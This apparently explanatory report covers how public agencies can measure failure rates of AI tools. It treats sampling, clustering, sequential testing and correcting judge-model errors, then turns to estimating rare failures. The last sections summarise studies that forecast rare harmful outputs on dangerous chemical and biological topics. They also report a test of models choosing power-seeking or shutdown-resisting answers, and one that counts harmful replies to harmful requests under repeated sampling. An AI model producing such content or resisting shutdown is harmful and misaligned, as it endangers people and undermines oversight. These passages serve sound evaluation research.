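Checking the number of cases in the last row would take one expert about nine years. Most agencies therefore can't establish limits much below 0.1% by sampling alone. A later section covers other methods for rare failures.

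A test can continue after a failure if the plan allowed for it from the start. Setting a 1% limit takes 473 cases if the plan permits one failure and 628 if it permits two.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat approval as a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit and approves the tool only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption. Such a test can mistakenly approve a bad tool or reject a good one. The rule of three holds the chance of the first mistake to 5% but does not limit the chance of the second. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. An agency that expects a tool to be only a little better than the limit should plan a much larger test that allows some failures.

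### Sampling groups separately

Random samples contain few cases of uncommon kinds. Stratified sampling divides the caseload into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each.

Suppose an office has 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are complex and 9,000 routine. Staff check 200 of each and find 20 failures among the complex cases and 2 among the routine ones. The failure rates are 10% and 1%. Weighting each by its share of the caseload gives

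0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

Dividing 22 failures by 400 cases gives 5.5%, almost three times the correct estimate, because complex cases make up half the sample but only a tenth of the work. If an office had oversampled easy cases instead, the same calculation would give a rate that was too low.

The margin of error on the 1.9% estimate is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, but this is rough because the sample contained only two failures among routine cases. A simple random sample of 400 would give nearly the same margin but include only about 40 complex cases. The stratified sample measures the failure rate for complex cases much more precisely without requiring more cases to be checked.

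*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the weights that define the rate from the proportions in which staff draw the sample. The weights should match the real workload, for example as recorded in usage logs, while the sampling proportions can be whatever is most efficient. The classical rule for getting the most precise overall rate, Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample size proportional to its share of the caseload times the standard deviation of its results. Here that means checking about 100 complex and 300 routine cases, which cuts the margin to about 1.2 points. The gain is small, and the office would know less about its complex cases, so equal samples seem the better choice. If complex cases cost more to mark, the rule also divides by the square root of the cost per case, so the office would check fewer of them.

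Benefit agencies already weight their checks in this way. The US regulation on checking SNAP, the federal food-benefit programme, requires states that stratify their samples to weight each group in proportion to its estimated caseload (reproduced on CustomsMobile). The weights will soon affect state budgets, because from October 2027 a state's payment error rate will generally determine what share of benefits it must fund itself, from 0% to 15% (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *SNAP Quality Control*).

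### What an overall rate can hide

Suppose an agency tests a translation tool on 2,000 cases and finds no failures. The 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.15%. If only 40 of those cases were in Tigrinya, the limit for Tigrinya is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%. A tool that fails in one Tigrinya case in 14 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 40 cases.

Enlarging the random sample is an inefficient way to check a small group. If Tigrinya makes up 2% of the caseload, a random sample needs about 15,000 cases to include 299 Tigrinya cases. Drawing 299 cases from that group alone gives the same 1% limit for the group.

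Each 95% limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so if an agency sets limits for 20 languages, one wrong limit would be unsurprising. To be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold, the agency can allow each only a 0.25% chance of error. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes a 6, and the limit for a language with 40 clean cases rises from 7% to 14%.

Guarantees for separate groups therefore require many more cases. A 1% limit for each of nine languages takes 2,691 cases even without that correction, against 299 for the caseload as a whole. Hait also shows that adding up separate group intervals gives an unnecessarily wide overall interval. In a simple case with nine equal groups, it is at least three times as wide as an interval from the pooled sample. An agency that needs both should calculate the overall interval separately.

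The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) accepts a similar limitation in its yearly estimates of fraud and error. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) reports a random sample of 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment for the benefits it measured. The sample, which includes 3,998 Universal Credit claims, supports national estimates for each benefit. DWP publishes no regional estimates because the data cannot support them.

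### Cases that fail together

The binomial model is valid only if cases fail independently, and they don't when outputs share a cause of failure. A badly worded template can cause errors in every letter that uses it, and one office's poor scans can cause errors throughout its files. Ten correct letters from the same template are therefore much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than ten from different templates.

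Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation, ρ. It is 0 if outputs from the same office are no more alike than outputs from different offices, and 1 if each office's outputs all succeed or all fail together. With B cases from each office, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly

1 + ρ(B − 1),

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size.

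If 300 letters are checked, 30 from each of ten offices, and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9. The 300 letters then give about as much information as 77 independent ones. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4%, compared with 1% for 300 independent letters. Checking three letters from each of 100 offices would reduce the design effect to 1.2 and give an effective sample of 250. Spreading the same number of checks over more offices usually takes less work than checking more letters.

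Ignoring even mild clustering makes intervals less reliable. When Anglin simulated people who each contributed about three texts, with ρ around 0.1, intervals that ignored the clustering had average coverage of about 92% rather than 95%. Coverage was worse with about 30 texts per person, and good coverage then required correcting for the small number of people as well as for the effective sample size.

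*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) estimates the uncertainty from differences between clusters, so the tester doesn't have to know ρ. The method needs many clusters and doesn't work when the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so it can't be used on a test with no failures. ρ can't be estimated from such a test either, so the agency has to use a value from earlier tests, choose a pessimistic one, or count clusters instead of cases. If ten templates produce no failures, 26% of all templates could still be faulty, however many letters each of the ten produced.

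The same problem affects rates per statement. Twenty statements from one summary depend on the same transcript, so 50 such summaries are not 1,000 independent tests.

### Looking at the results early

Managers usually look at the results before a test finishes. If they can stop as soon as the results look good, each look gives them another chance to stop on a result that is good only by luck.

Suppose an office plans to approve a tool after 299 clean cases. If it finds one failure, it extends the test to 473 cases, and if it finds a second, to 628. Each sample size is valid if the office fixes it in advance. But if the office uses them one after another, it will approve a tool with a true failure rate of 1% about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Further extensions would raise this risk further.

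The more often evaluators check accumulating results, the more likely standard methods are to produce an error. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times as they came in. Standard ranking methods, designed to err at most 5% of the time, erred in 30% to 51% of runs. A sequential method, designed for repeated checks, erred in 1.6%.

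Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone looks and whenever the test stops. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets. A simple version for a 1% limit works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.00505 for each correct output.
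3. Halve it for each failure.
4. Approve the tool if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score cannot rise on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The office can check the score after every case, but the test is longer. Approval takes 595 cases with no failures, 734 with one and 872 with two, compared with 299, 473 and 628 in a fixed test. The bet in this example is deliberately simple, and better-chosen bets can reduce the number of cases needed.

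If an office plans only a few looks at the data, it can divide the 5% chance of error among them. With five looks at 1% each, the limit from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 4.6/n. This method is easy to explain to an auditor and probably good enough for a monthly report.

Some statisticians prefer Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior estimate of the rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the conclusion then depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the tester stopped. It also warns that the method can fail if testers choose new cases based on earlier results or if the model changes during the test. A model change is also a problem for the score above, because the count then mixes results from two versions of the model.

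### The objection that test cases never match live ones

These calculations are useful only if the test cases are representative of the cases the tool will be used on. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on draft US guidance for AI testing, point to a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in real use than on benchmarks. A larger test set wouldn't close such a gap, because 30,000 unrepresentative cases would give an agency a precise estimate of the failure rate for the wrong kind of case.

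NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need wider intervals because testers could have drawn many other test sets. *CELEUS* (2026) makes the same distinction in a sequential test, splitting the allowed error between estimating the rate in the test pool and generalizing from the pool to the population. Neither approach can correct for a test set drawn from a different population.

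How far the objection holds depends on where the cases came from:

- A random sample of live cases answers it for the period sampled, provided every case had a known chance of selection.
- A trial in the background, where the tool processes a random sample of incoming cases but nobody uses its output, comes close to answering it before launch. It works less well for chatbots, because people may ask different questions once the service exists.
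- A random sample of past cases answers it only if the work has stayed the same. Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix. If complex cases rose from 10% to 20% of the caseload in the earlier example, the expected failure rate would rise from 1.9% to 2.8%. Reweighting can't correct for a new form or a new law that makes routine cases harder.
- Published benchmarks, invented questions, complaints and cases that staff picked because they looked suspicious do not answer it at any sample size. They are useful for finding kinds of failure, but the share that fails is not an estimate of the live rate.

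DWP makes the same distinction between its estimates, which come from random samples, and its fraud investigations, which often start with a referral or a risk indicator. It warns readers not to compare the two sets of figures. The same caution would apply to the Home Office's 22% if staff picked summaries that looked wrong.

Even a random sample of live cases measures only past performance. DWP drew its latest sample between July 2024 and August 2025 and published the results in May 2026. That delay may be acceptable for a benefit system that changes slowly, but a language model could go through several versions in the same time, so an agency using one would need smaller and more frequent samples.

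Some live cases may also have no chance of selection, such as handwritten files that the sampling software cannot read. The agency can still calculate a worst case by assuming that the tool fails on all of them. If 5% of cases are missing from the list, 299 cases checked from the rest without a failure support an overall limit of about 6%, not 1%. If the agency then checks 59 of the missing files by hand and finds no failures, the limit falls to about 1.2%, though confidence that the limits for both groups hold is closer to 90% than 95%.

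## What if the people or models marking the outputs are wrong?

The sample sizes in the last section assume that every mark is right. If a checker wrongly flags 4% of correct outputs, a tool that never fails will appear to fail 4% of the time, and checking more outputs will only make the wrong figure more precise. An agency can correct for such errors if it knows how often its checkers make them. Finding that out takes a lot of human marking, and the corrections work worst when failures are rare.

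### Why reference labels are uncertain

Experts often disagree about casework. One asylum specialist may fail a summary for leaving out the date of an arrest, while another thinks the date makes no difference to the claim. Markers can also overlook omissions, because someone who skims a 50-page transcript can miss the same passage the model missed.

The law gives officials discretion. If a benefit office may accept a late claim for "good cause", two officers can decide the same claim differently and both act lawfully. A test that uses one officer's decision as the reference label will count some acceptable outputs as failures. It is better to ask markers whether an output is acceptable than whether it matches what they would have written.

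The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs that two markers judge alike, but this looks high whenever failures are uncommon. Suppose two specialists each fail 10 of 100 summaries and agree on 90 of the 100. They agree on only five failures, and each fails five summaries that the other passes. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

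Chance agreement here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If the specialists agree with each other no more than they agree with the model, an agency cannot conclude from their labels either that the model is worse than a specialist or that it is just as good. The specialists may differ only over borderline cases, while the model sometimes invents a criminal conviction. The most informative outputs are those where the specialists agree and the model differs. The agency can find them by having two people mark each output separately and a third settle the disagreements. It should also publish how often the third person was needed.

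A single human marker is an imperfect test, much like a judge model. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out the consequences. Suppose a tool fails on 2% of cases, and the markers catch 90% of the failures but wrongly fail 3% of the correct outputs. They will report a failure rate of

0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%,

more than double the true rate. If nobody knows how often the markers err, one mark per output cannot reveal the true rate, however large the sample.

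### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The same arithmetic run backwards gives a correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true failure rate, D the judge model's detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. The judge flags the real failures that it catches, which make up D × θ of all outputs, and the correct outputs that it wrongly flags, which make up F × (1 − θ). So

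flagged rate = D × θ + F × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate − F) / (D − F).

If a judge flags 8% of outputs, detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of correct outputs, the corrected failure rate is

(8% − 4%) / (80% − 4%) = 5.3%.

The table shows what happens per 10,000 outputs at this rate and when the same judge marks a tool that fails only 0.1% of the time.

| | True rate 5.3% | True rate 0.1% |
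|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 526 | 10 |
| Real failures flagged | 421 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 379 | 400 |
| Flagged rate | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Share of flags that are real | 53% | 2% |

At the lower rate, 98% of the flags are false alarms. The formula still gives the right answer if the agency knows the judge's error rates exactly, but a tiny error in those rates ruins the estimate. If the agency puts the false-alarm rate at 4.1% instead of the correct 4.0%, the corrected failure rate is negative. If it uses 3.9%, the corrected rate is 0.23%, more than twice the true rate.

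Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough is impractical. To estimate the 0.1% failure rate to within 0.1 of a percentage point, the agency would need people to mark roughly 255,000 correct outputs. If people looked for failures themselves, they would need to check only about 3,800 randomly chosen outputs for the same margin.

### Does a judge save any human marking?

Choi and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered 8,000 questions, and each model then marked the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the number of human labels needed for a Rogan-Gladen correction with the number needed for direct random checking at the same precision.

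The judge reduced the number of human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 marked answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels as checking with the judge. On a second benchmark with images, MMMU-Pro, the judge saved no labels in any pair. These results overstate how much the judges help, because the calculation assumes that the agency can pick the ideal mix of correct and incorrect outputs for measuring the judges. In practice, someone has to mark many outputs to find enough failures.

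As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly marked 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it took four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge that approved every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, because that is the share of questions GPT-5.5 answered correctly. An agency should therefore ask a supplier for a judge's detection and false-alarm rates as well as its accuracy.

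Choi and colleagues also found a simpler way to use a model's self-assessment. They had each model state its confidence in every answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and simulated human checks on a sample from each group. The models were often overconfident, but this did no harm because the stated confidence only decided the groups. With 200 human labels and samples in proportion to group size, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, against about 2.8 for simple random sampling. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups.

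### Biases that more judging does not remove

Researchers have found that judge models can favour an answer because of its position or format, or because they wrote it. Using such a judge to mark more outputs doesn't reduce this bias, because the errors are all in the same direction. In the CitizenQuery-UK study, one model marked its own answers and may have favoured them.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested two single prompts and a combination of several prompts on a collection of toxic online comments. The combination had a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate than either single prompt. They warn against using the same human-marked outputs to choose the best judge and then to measure it, because that judge's score will be partly due to luck.

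The problem is harder when people and the judge miss the same failures. Suppose a test contains 100 bad summaries, and 40 of them have omissions that neither the human markers nor the judge notices. The markers find the other 60, and the judge flags 54 of those. The judge's measured detection rate is 90%, but its real rate is 54%. Standard corrections, including one that Choi and colleagues derive for imperfect human labels, assume that people and the judge err independently. That seems unlikely for omissions, so at least some markers should read the source and list what a summary must contain before they see the model's summary.

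### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge's many marks with a few human ones, without estimating the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. It works as follows:

1. A judge marks a large random sample of outputs. Say it flags 8.0% of 10,000.
2. People mark a smaller random sample from the same workload, and the judge marks these outputs as well. Say that of 500 outputs, people fail 27 (5.4%) and the judge flags 41 (8.2%).
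3. The agency subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on those 500. The judge's figure is too high by 2.8 percentage points.
4. The agency subtracts this gap from the judge's rate on the large sample, which gives 8.0% − 2.8% = 5.2%.

Because the 500 are chosen at random, the gap among them is a fair estimate of the gap among the 10,000, whatever kinds of mistake the judge makes. If staff picked the 500 because they looked suspicious, the correction would be wrong.

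A refined version, which statisticians call PPI++, lets the agency decide how far to rely on the judge:

estimate = human failure rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the human-marked sample).

This is the ordinary method when λ is 1, and it leaves out the judge's marks when λ is 0. The best value in between can be estimated from the data. For the example judge it is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 5.4% + 0.49 × (8.0% − 8.2%) = 5.3%.

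The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the example judge, with 500 human-marked outputs, 10,000 judge-marked ones and a true failure rate of 5.3%.

| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 500 human marks alone | ±2.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.5 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the one from human marks alone, even though it uses another 10,000 outputs. PPI++ is more precise, and matching its precision with human marking alone would take about 800 outputs. But at a true failure rate of 0.1%, the best λ for this judge drops to about 0.02, and using the judge reduces the human marking needed by only about 1%. Prediction-powered inference avoids the wild results of Rogan-Gladen at low rates mainly because it gives the judge's marks very little weight.

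In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples ordinary prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that PPI++ makes the best possible use of pass/fail marks under the usual assumptions. They also simulated judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, using 2,000 outputs of which people had marked about 20, 100 or 200. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the ordinary method. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The simulated rates ran from 10% to 90%, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures.

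Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes for three pairs of models, and the researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as known. They repeated this 1,000 times, calculating 90% intervals each time. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals based on the raw judge marks never contained the true result. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen.

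Even the better intervals are too wide for most decisions. The textbook formula would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges here were too weak to reduce the amount of human marking needed, though PPI++ did keep them from making the estimates much worse.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human marks, estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible. To prevent this, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human marks to compute a range for the detection rate and another for the false-alarm rate, each with a 75% probability of containing the true value. A program then searches within those ranges for the combination of failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that best fits all the marks.

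They tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. Compared with methods such as PPI++, it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is only about a 5% cut in the typical error. A version that first sorted outputs by the judge's confidence cut the squared error by up to about 30%, or the typical error by about 16%. The gains were largest when human marks were scarce.

If the range for the judge's detection rate or false-alarm rate excludes the true value, the estimate will be biased, and no amount of extra judging will remove the bias. A very wide range makes little difference. The false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. Shen and colleagues' formula for fixed error rates implies that, at a true failure rate of 1%, a mistake in the false-alarm rate distorts the result 99 times as much as an equal mistake in the detection rate. They also compute the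 ranges from the same human marks that they use for the final estimate. This worked in their tests, but their mathematical analysis does not cover it.

Sometimes an agency only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues convert that limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. If the failure limit is 10%, the example judge should flag 4% + 0.76 × 10% = 11.6% of outputs from a tool exactly at the limit. With the same 500 human marks and 10,000 judge marks, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so the agency can approve the tool if the judge flags less than about 9.7% of its outputs.

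Feng and colleagues also derive when this test is more likely to approve a good tool than one using the human marks alone. With L for the limit, the condition is

(D − F)² > [L² × D(1 − D)/θ + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

For the example judge and a true failure rate of 5.3%, the left side is 0.58 and the right side is 1.27, so the agency would do better to ignore the judge's marks. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the judge helped when it was good, but tests based on prediction-powered inference usually performed better than this one. The method's approximations can also be inaccurate when failures are rare or the human-marked sample is tiny.

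### When the judge's accuracy depends on the model it marks

One practical attraction of Rogan-Gladen is that an agency could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. This is safe only if the judge is equally good at marking each model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly reusing error rates can go wrong.

He had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark MMLU-Pro answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. For Mistral Large, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates (D − F) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

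| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3's estimated lead in biology (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human marks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that wrongly ruled out any lead for it. Measuring the judge separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

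Fiedler recommends comparing D − F across models before sharing a correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in D − F could have been zero. Yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, and the interval excluded a tie. He advises evaluators to publish the judge's error rates with intervals, and to weaken their claims when these look bad instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

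An agency can have the same problem when it moves to a new version of a model. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 5.3%, but the new version writes longer answers and the example judge's false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 6%. The judge will then flag 9.9% of outputs. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a failure rate of 7.8%, which makes the new version look much worse than it is. Prediction-powered inference avoids this if people mark a fresh random sample from the new version, so reusing old human marks saves much less work than it appears to.

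### How the US food-benefit programme checks its checkers

SNAP had to deal with biased markers long before language models existed. States review samples of their own cases and have a financial reason to find few mistakes. Federal staff therefore recheck some of each state's reviewed cases and use the difference between the two sets of findings to adjust the state's error rate.

The sample sizes depend on the state's caseload. The state figures below come from *§ 275.11 Sampling* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as of July 2026. The federal figures come from its *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, as of June 2026.

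| Minimum cases per year | Smallest caseloads | Largest caseloads |
|---|---|---|
| Households receiving benefits, state review | 300 | 2,400, or 1,020 |
| Households receiving benefits, federal recheck | 150 | 400 |
| Refusals, suspensions and terminations, state review | 150 | 800, or 680 |
| Refusals, suspensions and terminations, federal recheck | 75 | 160 |

Where the table gives two figures, a state can use the lower one if it promises not to challenge its error rate on the grounds that the sample was too small. It must select cases by probability sampling and may not swap a difficult case for an easier one. Some cases, including households under investigation for deliberate violations, fall outside the sample, so the published rates do not cover them.

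Federal reviewers work from the household's file and the state's own review, and they may phone the household or investigate in person. If a state disputes a finding, it can ask for a ruling from an arbitrator who took no part in the recheck and has 20 days to decide. In its *SNAP QC Update* from around 2016, FNS, the agency that runs SNAP, also describes an internal process set up in 2009 to monitor how well the rechecks work.

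This follows the same logic as prediction-powered inference, with state reviewers in place of the judge model. Suppose a state finds that it paid out 6% of its benefit money wrongly. In the cases that federal staff recheck, the state had found 5.5% and the federal reviewers find 7.5%. Adding this two-point gap to the state's 6% gives a corrected rate of 8%. Survey statisticians call this design double sampling, and they often use a regression to decide how much weight to give the first reviewers' marks, as PPI++ does with λ.

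An agency could copy most of SNAP's review process for a language model, with a judge model as the first reviewer and 400 human rechecks a year. For the example judge, PPI++ would then estimate a failure rate of 5.3% to within about 1.7 percentage points. But the people who recheck the judge model should mark each output before they see the judge's verdict. SNAP's federal reviewers see what the state decided, which may make them more likely to agree with it.

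## How can failures too rare to show up in a test be estimated?

A failure that affects 1 case in 10,000 will occur about 200 times a year in a service that handles 2 million cases. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has a 90% chance of missing it. If the test finds no failures, the agency can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows about 6,000 failures a year.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of these rare failures in three ways: extrapolating from the cases on which a model comes closest to failing, sampling from a related model that fails more often, and splitting a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. All three can save a lot of testing, but they depend on assumptions that an agency would find hard to check, and none of the studies below tested them on casework.

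### Rare cases and rare runs

The tool failure rate is the probability of failure averaged over every case in the caseload. An average of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every case, because the software occasionally picks an unlikely token and the rest of the answer follows from it. It could also mean that the model always fails on 1 case in 10,000, perhaps because it misreads a form that few people use, and never fails on the others.

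If every case carries the same 1-in-10,000 risk, 100,000 reruns of one typical case will produce about ten failures. If all the risk comes from one unusual form, those reruns will produce none, and the agency has to find that form to see the failures. Real caseloads probably contain both kinds of risk, so it matters whether a method tests different cases, reruns one case, or does both.

### Extrapolating from the cases closest to failure

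A case that passes a test may have had a 5% chance of failing or a 0.0005% chance, and a single run can't show which. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance for every test case and use the highest values to predict what will happen in a much larger caseload. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

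1. Estimate each test case's failure probability, p. The tester can run the case many times and count the failures, or read off the probability that the model gives to each token of a particular bad answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the test cases scored at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, and extend the line to the number of cases expected in use.

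If S is the score that 1 case in n reaches or exceeds, the line is

ln(1/n) = a × S + b,

and the failure probability at that point is exp(−exp(−S)).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values in large samples tends towards one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is almost straight. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape from language models but do not prove that it applies.

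Suppose 1 test case in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1%. The line then gives the bottom two rows of this table.

| Number of cases | Highest per-case failure probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |

An agency usually runs each case once, so it cares less about the single worst case than about the total number of failures. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in n cases, which is

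1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when the chance of failure on each case is tiny. If an agency handles 2 million cases in a year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it should expect two failures that year and has an 86% chance of at least one.

To test the forecasts, the researchers chose 19 topics on dangerous chemicals or biological agents and had a model write 100,000 questions on each. A failure meant producing a particular sentence that contained harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

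The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when going from 900 questions to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all sample sizes. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into multiples of the true value.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
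| Share of questions that fail routinely | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test questions | 19 times | 330 times |
| Forecasts of the highest probability that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line clearly does better and is less likely to give false comfort. But an average error of 47 times is hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 2,500. An agency with a single forecast would not know whether it was one of the bad ones. Even an error of a factor of ten is large, since a forecast of 200 failures a year could mean 20 or 2,000.

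Most of these tests used token probabilities, which take only one pass through the model but cover only one wording of the bad answer. A smaller test collected 100 or 500 answers to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and marked them with a keyword search. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. In settings where the model failed less than half the time on every test question but more than half the time on a later one, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. The probabilities were much higher in this test, because 100 runs cannot measure a probability below 1%.

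Running 1,000 cases 100 times each produces 100,000 outputs. At half an hour per output, one expert would need about 30 years to mark them. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop early on cases that hardly ever fail, because only the ten highest scores affect the line. That would reduce the work, but there would still be too many interview summaries to mark by hand.

The researchers also ran a test closer to ordinary use. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally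 accurate.

For public bodies, the main weakness is the assumption that the worst test cases resemble the worst cases in the full caseload. Suppose 1 case in 20,000 includes an old form that the model always misreads. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing no such case, in which case the ten highest scores come from other kinds of case and the line fitted to them does not reflect the form. In an annual caseload of 2 million, the form would cause 100 failures. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail, and they did not study what happens when live cases differ from test cases. Their forecasts also covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas a caseload of 2 million is 2,000 times as large as a test of 1,000.

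### Sampling from a model that fails more often

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study different runs of the same case using importance sampling, an old statistical method that collects data where failures are common and then corrects for oversampling them. They alter the model so that it fails more often and sample outputs from the altered version. They then compute how likely the original model would have been to produce each output, and give less weight to outputs it would rarely produce.

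With k outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of [P(output) / Q(output)] × h(output).

P is the probability that the original model gives to that output, Q is the probability that the altered model gives to it, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model produces 100 failures in 1,000 outputs, and each failure is 1,000 times less likely from the original, so its weight is 0.001. The estimated failure probability is

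100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. A thousand outputs from the original model would most likely have contained no failures at all.

The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can, but in practice it also has to produce each kind reasonably often. If the original model fails in three ways and the altered model almost always fails in one of them, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss the other two, making the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues therefore choose an altered model that stays fairly close to the original, which also stops a few heavily weighted outputs from dominating the result.

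They first measured how much a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five fairly small models 313 requests for harmful help, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always using the likeliest token | 10,000 answers with random choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|
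| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
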